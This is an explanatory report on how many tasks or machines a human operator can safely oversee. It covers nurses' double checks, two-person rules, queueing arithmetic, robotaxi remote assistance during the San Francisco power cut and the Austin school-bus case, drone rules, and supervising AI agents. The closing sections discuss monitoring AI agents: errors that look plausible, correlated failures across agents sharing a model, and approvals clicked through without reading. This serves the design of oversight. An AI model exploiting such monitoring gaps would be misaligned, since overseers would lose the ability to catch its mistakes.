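Fylan and colleagues describe another option, a "supported single check", in which one nurse prepares and checks the medicine and asks a colleague only about a particular point, such as a complicated calculation. This keeps what may have been useful about the voluntary checks in Sydney. It depends on nurses knowing when they are unsure, so it will not help when a nurse makes a mistake without doubting it.

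### From students to trained staff

Most participants in the Berlin and Skitka experiments were students who worked with strangers for an hour or two, and nobody would be hurt if they missed something. Professionals have more training and more to lose, which could make them more careful, but people in a laboratory know they are being studied, which tends to reduce loafing. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch expects the loss to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but her team had not tested this. Cymek names the laboratory setting as the main limitation and calls for studies of skilled workers in their own workplaces.

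The existing studies of trained staff suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, though it is not always large. In the 2026 trial, the less experienced nurses loafed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. According to Cymek, some mammogram studies found that two radiologists detected slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and one found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

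The trial's percentages are unlikely to hold where errors are rarer. The nurses met about one planted error for every two doses, and would have learned quickly that there were errors to find. A checker who meets a serious error once a year has much less reason to stay alert.

Some hospitals are trying to do without routine double checks. A cancer center in Singapore that made them optional recorded six to eight medication errors a year beforehand and four afterward, but these figures came from staff reports, which miss many errors. In England, Fylan and colleagues plan to make single checks the default in six hospital services, with observers counting errors before and after. They exclude cancer wards, which have their own checking procedures. The study has no comparison group, so it can show whether wards can make the change but not whether patients are as safe afterward. The researchers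 plan to test safety in a randomized trial. Hospitals also use double checks to deter staff from stealing opioids and other controlled drugs, a benefit that error counts do not measure.

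## How do load limits and two-person rules affect each other?

A second check takes someone's time, so a two-person rule uses some of the attention that a load limit protects. Suppose two operators each receive 10 requests an hour, and each request takes 3 minutes, so each operator is busy 50% of the time. A new rule then requires them to confirm some of each other's requests, at 3 minutes per confirmation. The waits in the table come from the simple queueing formula for random arrivals.

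| Share of requests needing confirmation | Own requests | Confirmations | Busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 40% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 70% | 7 minutes |
| All | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the operators must confirm all of each other's requests, the pair can handle no more requests than one person could without the rule. Even if only 20% need confirmation, the employer would have to cut each operator's own requests from 10 an hour to about 8 to keep them busy 50% of the time. A limit of 10 requests per operator would not reflect this added work, because each operator receives 10 in every row, so a load limit needs to count confirmations as well as requests.

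Real confirmations can take much more or less time than this. Approving a routine payment may take seconds, while the nurses in Sydney needed 6.4 minutes per check.

Joint action is harder to arrange, because both people must be free at the same moment. If each is busy 60% of the time, independently of the other, both are free only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A check that can wait needs only the colleague, who is free 40% of the time and can take the request from a queue. For both to be free half the time, each could be busy at most about 29% of the time.

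Two operators' busy periods are often not independent. If the same storm overloads both, their quiet periods will coincide too, so the average may be better than 16%. But they will be hardest to bring together during the storm, when they may need each other most.

### What happens to checks on a busy ward

People who are short of time may skip the check or do only part of it. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, described in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, 83% said that staff shortages and heavy workloads hindered double checks, and 65% said that having no second nurse available did. In a related study, observers found that nurses followed most steps of the checking procedure more than 90% of the time but independently calculated the dose only 30% of the time. That step takes more thought than most of the others, so it may be one of the first that busy nurses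 skip.

A two-person rule can't work when too few staff are free to follow it, however well the hospital writes it. Human Reliability describes a nurse who gave up on a required check because she could not find anyone to do it. At another hospital, where the rules required a second check on every intravenous infusion, two nurses spent a night looking after 12 patients. Two of the patients needed one-to-one attention, which left nobody to make the checks or care for the other ten.

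### Does a second operator double the output?

Adding an operator could provide the spare time that checks need, but coordinating also adds work. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs who searched a simulated area for explosives. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others also had eight that swept for mines outdoors.

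Pairs found more than people working alone, but less than twice as much. In the bombs-only version, people working alone found 5 bombs on average and pairs found about 7. In the other version, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. This was partly because the pairs were running out of useful work. There were only five buildings to search, and the easiest mines to find were near the entrances, so each additional mine took longer to find.

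But the pairs did have more attention to spare. In the version with mines, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and felt less time pressure. Confirming a colleague's action is a similar kind of interruption, so this is encouraging for two-person rules, but tentative, because the groups were small and the pairs were couples or friends who had a few minutes' extra practice.

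Whetten and colleagues then simulated how operators could use spare capacity. In their model, a robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and falls as soon as the operator leaves. An operator with spare time can return before performance has fallen far. Total output was highest when the operator used only half of the available capacity. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication.

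This comparison does not show that the second operator is worth the cost, because the pair has twice as much labor for the same ten robots. The 50% figure also depends on the model's assumptions. If robots worked equally well until they needed help, returning to them early would gain nothing.

### What coordination costs

How a team divides its work affects how much its members need to talk. Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, asked whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. They tested ten three-person teams, with three simulated vehicles per person. A scouting vehicle had to identify each contact on a map before a second vehicle could deliver aid or destroy a threat. In specialized teams, each person controlled all the vehicles of one type, while in mixed teams each person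 controlled one of each type and could do any job.

Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) report in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* that specialized teams were faster overall, while mixed teams did better when contacts arrived in bursts. The evidence for the overall difference is doubtful because the published test statistic is too small for the stated significance level. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how output grows with team size.

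Records of what the teams did show that mixed teams sent two vehicles to the same contact about 17 times per session, compared with about 10 for specialized teams. Some contacts waited with no vehicle assigned while other vehicles sat idle. Teams that exchanged more messages left contacts waiting for less time, so talking less would not necessarily have saved time.

A better display reduced the need to talk in a second experiment with 24 mixed teams. It marked contacts that someone had already claimed and listed those that nobody had. With both aids, teams sent an average of 5 messages instead of about 14 and dealt with each contact in 242 seconds instead of 292. A list of pending confirmations that shows who has claimed each one might help in the same way.

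*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, describes a different experiment, in which 24 pairs of people each used 24 simulated robots to search for disaster victims. Half the pairs shared all their robots, and the other half split them so that each person controlled 12. Both groups found similar numbers of victims, but people who shared robots reported a lower workload. They also talked for 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for the pairs who split them.

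Sharing can be worth this extra conversation when work arrives unevenly. Take two operators who are each busy 60% of the time with 3-minute tasks. With separate queues, the mean wait is 4.5 minutes. If both take tasks from one queue, the standard formula gives 1.7 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. The extra two minutes of talk took up about 8% of the session. If it raised each operator's load from 60% to 68%, the mean wait in the shared queue would rise only to 2.6 minutes.

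Loafing could reduce this benefit. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, sharing the robots balanced the work less well than giving each partner a fixed half of them when tasks arrived evenly and one partner was slow to take them. Sharing still did better when one half of the robots produced most of the work.

### Four ways to write a load limit

An overloaded person is badly placed to notice or report the problem, so a load limit should work even if they say nothing.

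A fixed ceiling, such as Medicare's four-operation limit, passes this test most easily because nobody has to judge the operator's condition. But a number that suits ordinary cases may be too high for difficult ones and needlessly low for easy ones. The ceiling can allow for this by giving difficult cases and confirmations extra weight, but a more complicated count is harder to check mid-shift.

A threshold that triggers a review, like the FAA's traffic values, leaves more room for judgment and doesn't require the controller to ask for help. But managers may accept the extra load, and a traffic forecast can't include an emergency like the one that occupied a LaGuardia controller.

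A supervisor's discretion is more flexible than a count or a forecast because it can respond to things they leave out. But it depends on a second person noticing the overload, and that person may miss it because they are tired, busy or used to the situation. This happened before the Washington collision, and the NTSB named the lack of a process for assessing risks in real time among the causes. Discretion is safer if supervisors can lower the load freely but must record a reason for raising it above a set level.

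The fourth design measures the operator's workload and adapts to it, so it could detect an overload that everyone in the room has missed. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a simulated air traffic display that hides all but critical alarms when brain signals indicate that the controller's workload is high. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* reports a test on 14 people of a system that adds eye tracking to measure vigilance and adjusts the amount of automation in response.

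These systems change the display or the automation but do not limit how many cases an operator has. Hiding alarms also makes the operator depend on the software to identify the critical ones. *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (2020) comes closer to an adaptive limit. It proposes sharing robots among operators according to each operator's monitored condition. That would help if one operator were overloaded and another had time to spare, but not if both were overloaded.

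Adaptive displays have shown modest benefits in tests so far. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, asked 30 volunteers to supervise six simulated drones. A new display tracked where the volunteers were looking and suggested which drone to help first. They completed 97.3% of their tasks with it and 95.4% with an ordinary display, a difference of about three tasks in 170. The new display also turned red when a drone was running out of time, so the eye tracking may not explain the improvement.

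Automatic relief can also interrupt people at the wrong moment. In two of their three sessions, the software prompted the pairs searching for victims to move on after 30 seconds with one robot. In pairs with 12 robots each, people took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim who had come into view when there was no prompt, 88 seconds when they could ignore the prompt, and 129 seconds when the software forced them to switch. The forced switch went to a random robot, which is a crude design, but a system that removes cases from an overloaded operator could cause similar confusion. Stopping new cases first would be safer.

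For now, a fixed ceiling with a review threshold below it seems the most dependable choice. Measured workload could add another warning, but the evidence is too limited for it to replace the ceiling.

### Which actions need two people?

Because each confirmation takes time, an organization has to choose where to require one. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong and a second person catches half of the errors. If each check takes 3 minutes, catching one error takes 10 hours of checking. If the organization can pick out a group of actions in which one in 10 is wrong, checking that group takes one hour per error caught. Ten hours may still be worthwhile if the error would kill someone.

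Irreversible actions are strong candidates for a two-person rule, because nobody can correct a mistake afterward. For example, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes a Japanese hospital that requires two people to check blood transfusions. Severity can also justify a rule, because some reversible mistakes do great harm before anyone notices. The same review describes hospitals that require a second nurse for injections of high-risk drugs but not for other medicines. These rules are easy to apply because staff can know in advance which actions they cover.

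Rarity is one reason to have a second person check an action, because people have less practice at unusual actions and checking them takes little time overall. The review's examples of people using rarity to decide what to check are mostly informal. Dutch nurses, for instance, said they were more likely to ask for a check on a medicine they did not often give. Rarity alone is a weak reason, though, because many unusual actions are harmless.

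Using uncertainty or estimated risk to choose which cases a second person checks could save the most time, and a large Swedish trial tested the use of estimated risk in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but several countries find this hard to sustain because they lack experienced readers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In the Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

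*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations needed only one reader and that radiologists' screen-reading work fell by 44.3%. This is close to the 45% reduction we would expect from an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm. Cancers that came to light after a clear screening numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

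This is good evidence that a screening program can drop most second readings without missing more cancers. It does not show that choosing cases by risk was enough by itself, because the software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. A control room that chose cases by risk without that help might do worse.

Selection by risk can also leave a dangerous case with only one reader if the software confidently gives it a low score. Organizations could reduce this problem by requiring two people for uncertain cases and for all irreversible or very harmful actions, whatever their score. A second check on a random sample of the remaining cases would show how many errors the selection misses.

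### Who should confirm?

The second checker is usually a colleague who has their own cases. This person is nearby, knows the work and needs no extra salary, but has to interrupt other tasks to help. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, many nurses said that helping colleagues with double checks distracted them from their own work, but only 7% thought there were too many checks.

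The alternative is to reserve someone for confirmations. In the opening example, each operator produces two confirmations an hour when the rule covers 20% of requests. A reserved person could serve five such operators and be busy half the time, which would bring each operator's busy time back down from 60% to 50%. The total amount of checking would stay the same, but confirmations would no longer interrupt people who have their own cases.

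A person held in reserve has to keep up with what is happening, and long quiet periods make this harder. Employers may also see the spare time as waste. Nuclear plants have long had a version of this role, called the shift technical advisor. NuScale's plan saves that salary by having a senior operator give the independent advice, but that operator may be as busy as everyone else in an emergency affecting several reactors.

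A compromise is to reserve someone only during busy periods, or to give one operator a lighter load and send confirmations to them first. Results from the pairs who answered more of the commander's questions suggest that a colleague with spare time can take on such work. But managers would have to resist filling that time with more cases.

Software can sometimes be the second checker. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which one radiologist with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. Using software this way frees a person, but it does not satisfy a rule that requires two people in case one is dishonest.

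### What happens when nobody answers?

If the second person does not respond, the system can hold the request, stop the process or let the action proceed.

Holding an action until two people agree works when delay does little harm. Under the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. In medicine, delay can be dangerous, as it was for the patient who went unfed for more than a day while waiting for an X-ray.

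Stopping suits processes that would become dangerous if they kept running while the request waits. Many trains have a device that applies the brakes if the driver fails to respond to a prompt. This involves only one person, but a process could also stop when a second person's confirmation is missing. The process must have a safe state to stop in, which a reactor may have but an aircraft in flight does not.

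Proceeding without approval makes sense when inaction is more dangerous than a mistake. For example, the emergency code for a cockpit door unlocks it after a delay unless someone inside refuses. Proceeding is much harder to justify for the simulated drones that fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, because nobody can undo a strike. It can also become the default without anyone choosing it. Dutch nurses reported that they often skipped double checks when they were busy or no colleague was available, although hospital rules required the checks for high-risk medicines.

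The busier the colleague is, the more often the default applies. Suppose a confirmation request joins the queue behind a colleague's other 3-minute tasks and times out if the colleague has not started on it within 5 minutes. Under the simple queueing model, the colleague would miss about 5% of requests if busy 20% of the time, 31% if busy 60% of the time, and 57% if busy 80% of the time.

At the highest load, more than half of the actions would go ahead on one person's decision if the default is to proceed, or be late if the default is to hold. Putting confirmations at the front of the queue would reduce both problems but make the colleague's own cases wait longer. An organization can track how often requests go unanswered as a warning that its operators have too much to do.

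## Do these limits hold for robotaxis, drones and AI agents?

Robotaxi companies already employ people to answer requests from machines. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or about one for every 43 cars. In the Coventry study, people monitored simulated cars best when they had five to seven, but Waymo's operators do a different job, and the ratio doesn't show how busy they are.

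### Why 1 to 43 is not a fan-out figure

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, and software assigns the question to a free operator with the right training. The operator gives advice, which the car may reject, and then returns to the pool. The next question may come from a car in another city. No operator is responsible for 43 particular cars or watches any car continuously.

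The 3,000 cars also include those that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 20 miles an hour while moving, only about 1,200 are typically moving at once, or about 17 per operator. But the 70 operators include a specialized team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so some may be unavailable for routine questions.

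The operators' workload depends on how often the cars send requests for help and how long each request takes. In an hour, seventy people can provide 252,000 seconds of work, or about 10.6 seconds for every mile the fleet drives. The table applies hypothetical request rates to Waymo's published mileage.

| One request every | Time to handle it | Operators busy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 20 seconds | 9% |
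| 5 miles | 20 seconds | 38% |
| 5 miles | 45 seconds | 85% |
| 2 miles | 30 seconds | 142% |

The staffing ratio is 1 to 43 in every row. In the first row, the same staff could support a fleet seven times as large and still be busy less than 70% of the time, while in the last row the service could not run.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for the missing figures in February 2026. All seven refused to reveal how often their operators step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In a letter published with Aurora's, Waymo called its request rate and operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential, saying competitors could learn from them.

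Waymo said that an operator's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an operator replies. It also said that better software had reduced the number of requests per mile. These claims make the upper rows of the table more plausible than the lower ones, but "a matter of seconds" could mean 5 seconds or 50.

May Mobility, another of the seven, objected that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers could mislead. The objection is fair for counts of requests, since one company might include requests that the car cancelled and another might not. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by asking for total operator time per mile.

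Any published figure would also need regular updating. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company did not give the total number of interactions, but such a large shift in the kind of work could easily change how long each request takes.

### Why a large pool can fail suddenly

Sharing operators among all the cars keeps waits very short on ordinary days. Suppose requests arrive at random and take 45 seconds each on average. If one person handled them alone and was busy 85% of the time, requests would wait more than four minutes on average. With a pool of 70 people who are just as busy, the standard formula gives an average wait of less than a second, because somebody is nearly always free or about to be.

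But short waits give managers little warning of overload. If requests rise by 30%, the same pool has about 10% more work than it can do. The backlog then grows steadily, and after an hour a new request waits about six minutes. Waymo's real pool is probably less flexible, because only operators with the right certification can answer each kind of question.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it can go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

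According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its depots had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and operators took longer to answer. Cars waiting for a confirmation stayed where they were, some at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

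Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to go and move it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted stops, since there were only 829 cars.

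Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic or in congestion from the power cut, so slow answers did not cause all of them. Stopping may protect a car's passengers, but it can endanger other people who need the road. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

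The average workload would not have predicted this. If all 7,000 crossings had each needed a 30-second confirmation, they would have required about 58 hours of work. That would have occupied about five operators if spread evenly over 11 hours, but 58 if packed into one hour, when cars in other cities also needed help. If Waymo had about 70 operators in December, as it did in February, a short peak could have overwhelmed them even though the day's total was modest.

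Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Darkness and evening traffic are plausible reasons. Hundreds of cars with the same software met the same problem and sent the same kind of request. The fan-out equation assumes that each machine needs help independently of the others, which was not true here.

Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend time on a car that still cannot move because another is in front of it. Meanwhile, cars stuck behind them may send new requests.

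### Whose failure was it?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after requests surged, which supports his view. But the software also decided when a car requested help and what it did while waiting, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. Missy Cummings, whose fan-out experiments appear earlier, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

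Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster, or to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation.

Reducing the number of questions is probably the better remedy for this kind of surge, because no company could afford enough staff to answer every car at once. But Waymo introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution", and without them nobody checks a car that misjudges a dark intersection. How much protection this removes depends on how often operators corrected the cars, which Waymo has not published.

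Another remedy is to limit the number of cars. Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. This limits the load on the whole pool and, unlike a fixed ratio, can respond to a surge. It has to take effect early, though, because a car already carrying a passenger cannot leave the road at once, and parking hundreds of cars may create more questions for the remote staff.

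The remaining safeguard is what a vehicle does if nobody answers. Interiano writes that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. This should work well for a single truck, but hundreds of robotaxis may not find places to stop in the same congested streets.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Operators can also answer quickly but wrongly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

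The car then sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the operator, who was in Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

Robotaxi companies often point out that their cars can reject bad advice. In its letter to the senator, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can do this when its own sensors show the danger, but advice is most likely to go unchecked when the car most needs it. In Austin, the car had requested help because its software was uncertain about what the sensors were detecting, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

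The operator may have looked too briefly, had a poor view or taken a cue from the other drivers. Waymo measures its operators on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage them to hurry, but the NTSB has not reported how busy this operator was. Markey's office asks whether the operator lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection, but both seem unlikely explanations. The Waymo operators without US licenses work in the Philippines, and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds for a US center would matter little when the bus was stationary.

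The case also shows the limits of fixing only the software. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update 3,067 cars after other incidents with school buses. The car in Austin did stop, and it drove on only after a person told it, in effect, that it could.

A two-person rule would suit this question because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only delay the car briefly. Waymo could let one operator keep the car where it is but require a second, who has not seen the first answer, to agree before the car passes. Such questions are presumably a small share of all requests, so the rule would add little work on average, but Waymo would need extra staff during the hours when school buses run.

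Some companies also limit how long their operators work. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's operators work less than eight hours and get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company cites evidence for its choice. Research on vigilance applies less directly to people who answer questions than to people who watch screens, but a 12-hour shift leaves more time for fatigue to build up than a shorter one.

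### A limit without a number for drones

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people in charge of them. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it covers uses such as deliveries, farming and aerial surveys, normally at or below 400 feet. The final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so the proposed terms may change.

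Under the proposal summarized in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), each company would have an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who direct the flights. A company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions", but the proposal sets no maximum number of aircraft per person.

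It does cap many fleets at between one and 100 aircraft, depending on the type of permit. The caps limit how much harm one company's operation could do, but not how many aircraft each coordinator has to watch. A company with 100 drones could have ten coordinators or one, as long as it met the general standard.

In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as drones become more autonomous. The industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, partly because nobody is on board. Responsibility would therefore move from an individual pilot to the company. This is a good reason not to require one pilot per drone, but it does not help a company decide whether one coordinator can manage 10 drones or 50. DroneXL describes the remaining job as making sure the automation works as it should, and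 people are not very good at that kind of monitoring.

The words "and emergency" could make the standard much stricter than it looks. Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention an hour, and a coordinator should be busy no more than half the time. One coordinator could then supervise 30 drones. But if a sudden storm forces every drone to land, each landing takes a minute of the coordinator's time, and the batteries will last another ten minutes, the limit is ten. If the drones can choose landing sites and land by themselves, the limit could be far higher than either figure.

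The NRC took a similar approach when it stopped requiring a fixed number of reactor operators and instead required each applicant to justify a staffing plan. A general standard can still apply as machines improve, but it depends on good evidence from the company and a regulator able to judge it. For drones, a convincing test would have to include an event that affects the whole fleet, since a coordinator could manage a long series of separate faults and still fail in a storm.

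### Do three AI tools equal three agents?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software. People often run several at once, and some employers want to know how many one person can supervise.

In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, those whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort. Self-reported productivity fell among people who used more than three AI tools, but this doesn't establish that three agents is the limit.

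The survey does not show this, mainly because the number of tools a person uses can differ from the number of agents they supervise. Someone might use three programs in turn to summarize meetings, draft emails and make slides, without supervising anything that runs by itself. Someone else might use a single coding tool to run ten agents, and would have far more to supervise.

People also reported their own effort and productivity. In the robot experiments described earlier, participants were poor judges of how many vehicles they could manage, and office workers may be no better. Someone who approves everything without reading it could feel productive, and a survey would not reveal their mistakes.

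A comparison between workers also can't establish what caused the difference, because people who use five tools may have more varied jobs or more disorganized employers. The result is still a useful warning that oversight is tiring and that adding tools can stop helping. To find a limit for agents, researchers would need to randomly assign people different numbers of agents, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many errors each person catches.

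### When checking takes longer than the work

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and its operator needs 10 minutes to check the result. The basic fan-out equation gives 20/10 + 1, or three agents, and the operator checks six pieces of work an hour.

If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes, fan-out falls to two. The operator still checks six pieces an hour because checking already took all their time, so faster agents do not help unless their work also becomes quicker to check.

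The opposite mistake is to raise fan-out by checking less. If an agent works for eight hours and a proper review takes two, one person can supervise five such agents. If the operator glances at each result for five minutes, the equation gives 97. The second figure is worthless, but the equation doesn't show this because it assumes that the operator has brought the machine back to an acceptable level of performance.

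It is harder to tell when an agent needs attention than when a robot does. A robot stuck behind a rock has visibly stopped, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may keep producing work that looks fine, so its neglect time may end without anyone noticing. In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, waits due to unnoticed problems were more than seven times as long as waits in the queue. The gap could well be larger with agents, and later work may depend on the mistake by the time somebody finds it.

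Automatic tests can shorten the review, and they work best when the requirements are precise. A test can show in seconds whether a program sorts a list correctly, but testing whether a report has left out an important objection is much harder. A person who can supervise ten agents on easily tested tasks may therefore manage only one or two when the work is hard to test.

### When requests vary in length

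The equation also assumes that every interaction takes the same time, but an agent may need anything from a two-word answer to a review of a large piece of work. If nine requests in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes 20 minutes, the average is about two and a half minutes. With 12 requests an hour arriving at random, the operator is busy about half the time, which seems manageable.

Requests wait about eight minutes on average because some take much longer to review than others. The simple queueing formula would give about two and a half minutes. If the operator always takes short requests first, the short ones still wait four and a half minutes on average, because they often arrive during a long review.

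For many AI agents, these waits are only an inconvenience. A waiting car can block an ambulance and a waiting drone can run out of battery, but a paused agent can usually stay paused overnight. Someone supervising these agents could therefore be busy more of the time than an air traffic controller without putting anyone in danger. The exceptions are agents that control equipment, respond to an attack on a computer network, or keep working while they wait.

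### When many agents fail together

Agents that use the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, much as Waymo's cars all had trouble with the same traffic lights. Suppose an operator gives similar tasks to a batch of 20 agents, each with a 5% chance of getting its task wrong, and has time to fix four errors. The average is one error per batch whether or not the errors are independent. But if they are independent, more than four agents will fail in only about one batch in 400, while if the agents always succeed or fail together, all 20 will fail in one batch in 20.

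Real agents probably fall between these extremes, since they see different material and their output is partly random. To find out where in that range they are, an operator would have to run a trial of the whole group on related tasks and count how often many fail at once, because the failure rate of a single agent would not show this.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. When 20 agents give the same answer, an operator may take their agreement as evidence that the answer is right. Another agent checking the work may miss the error too if it uses the same model, because it is prone to the same mistakes. A different model would probably be a better checker, and one that also worked from different evidence would be better still.

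When problems are similar, a single correction may solve all of them. Waymo's new blackout marker gives every car in the area the same information, so the cars no longer have to send separate requests. Software could similarly group identical questions from agents and let the operator answer once, turning an hour of work into a few minutes. A wrong answer would also reach every agent, so these shared answers are among the best candidates for a second person's approval.

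### Approving what agents want to do

An operator can also require agents to ask before certain actions, such as deleting files or sending messages. This is management by consent. If ten agents each ask 12 times an hour, an operator with no other work has 30 seconds for each request. Spending three seconds on each would keep the operator busy only 10% of the time, but that is too little time to consider most of them.

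Utilization is therefore a poor measure of whether approvals work, because it falls when people stop reading. The approval rate is also ambiguous, since a rate of 99% could mean that the agents almost always ask for something reasonable or that the operator clicks "yes" out of habit. Inserting harmless test requests that ought to be refused could reveal which is happening, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images.

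If agents asked for approval less often, their supervisor would have more time for each request. They could act without asking when a mistake would be easy to undo, as when editing a copy of a document, and ask only when it would not. For the few actions that could do serious and permanent harm, an employer could require two people to agree, as Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act does for biometric matches. If ten agents each made one such request a day, a second person who spent five minutes checking each would need 50 minutes a day. Giving all 120 requests an hour the same check would take ten hours of work for every hour the agents run.
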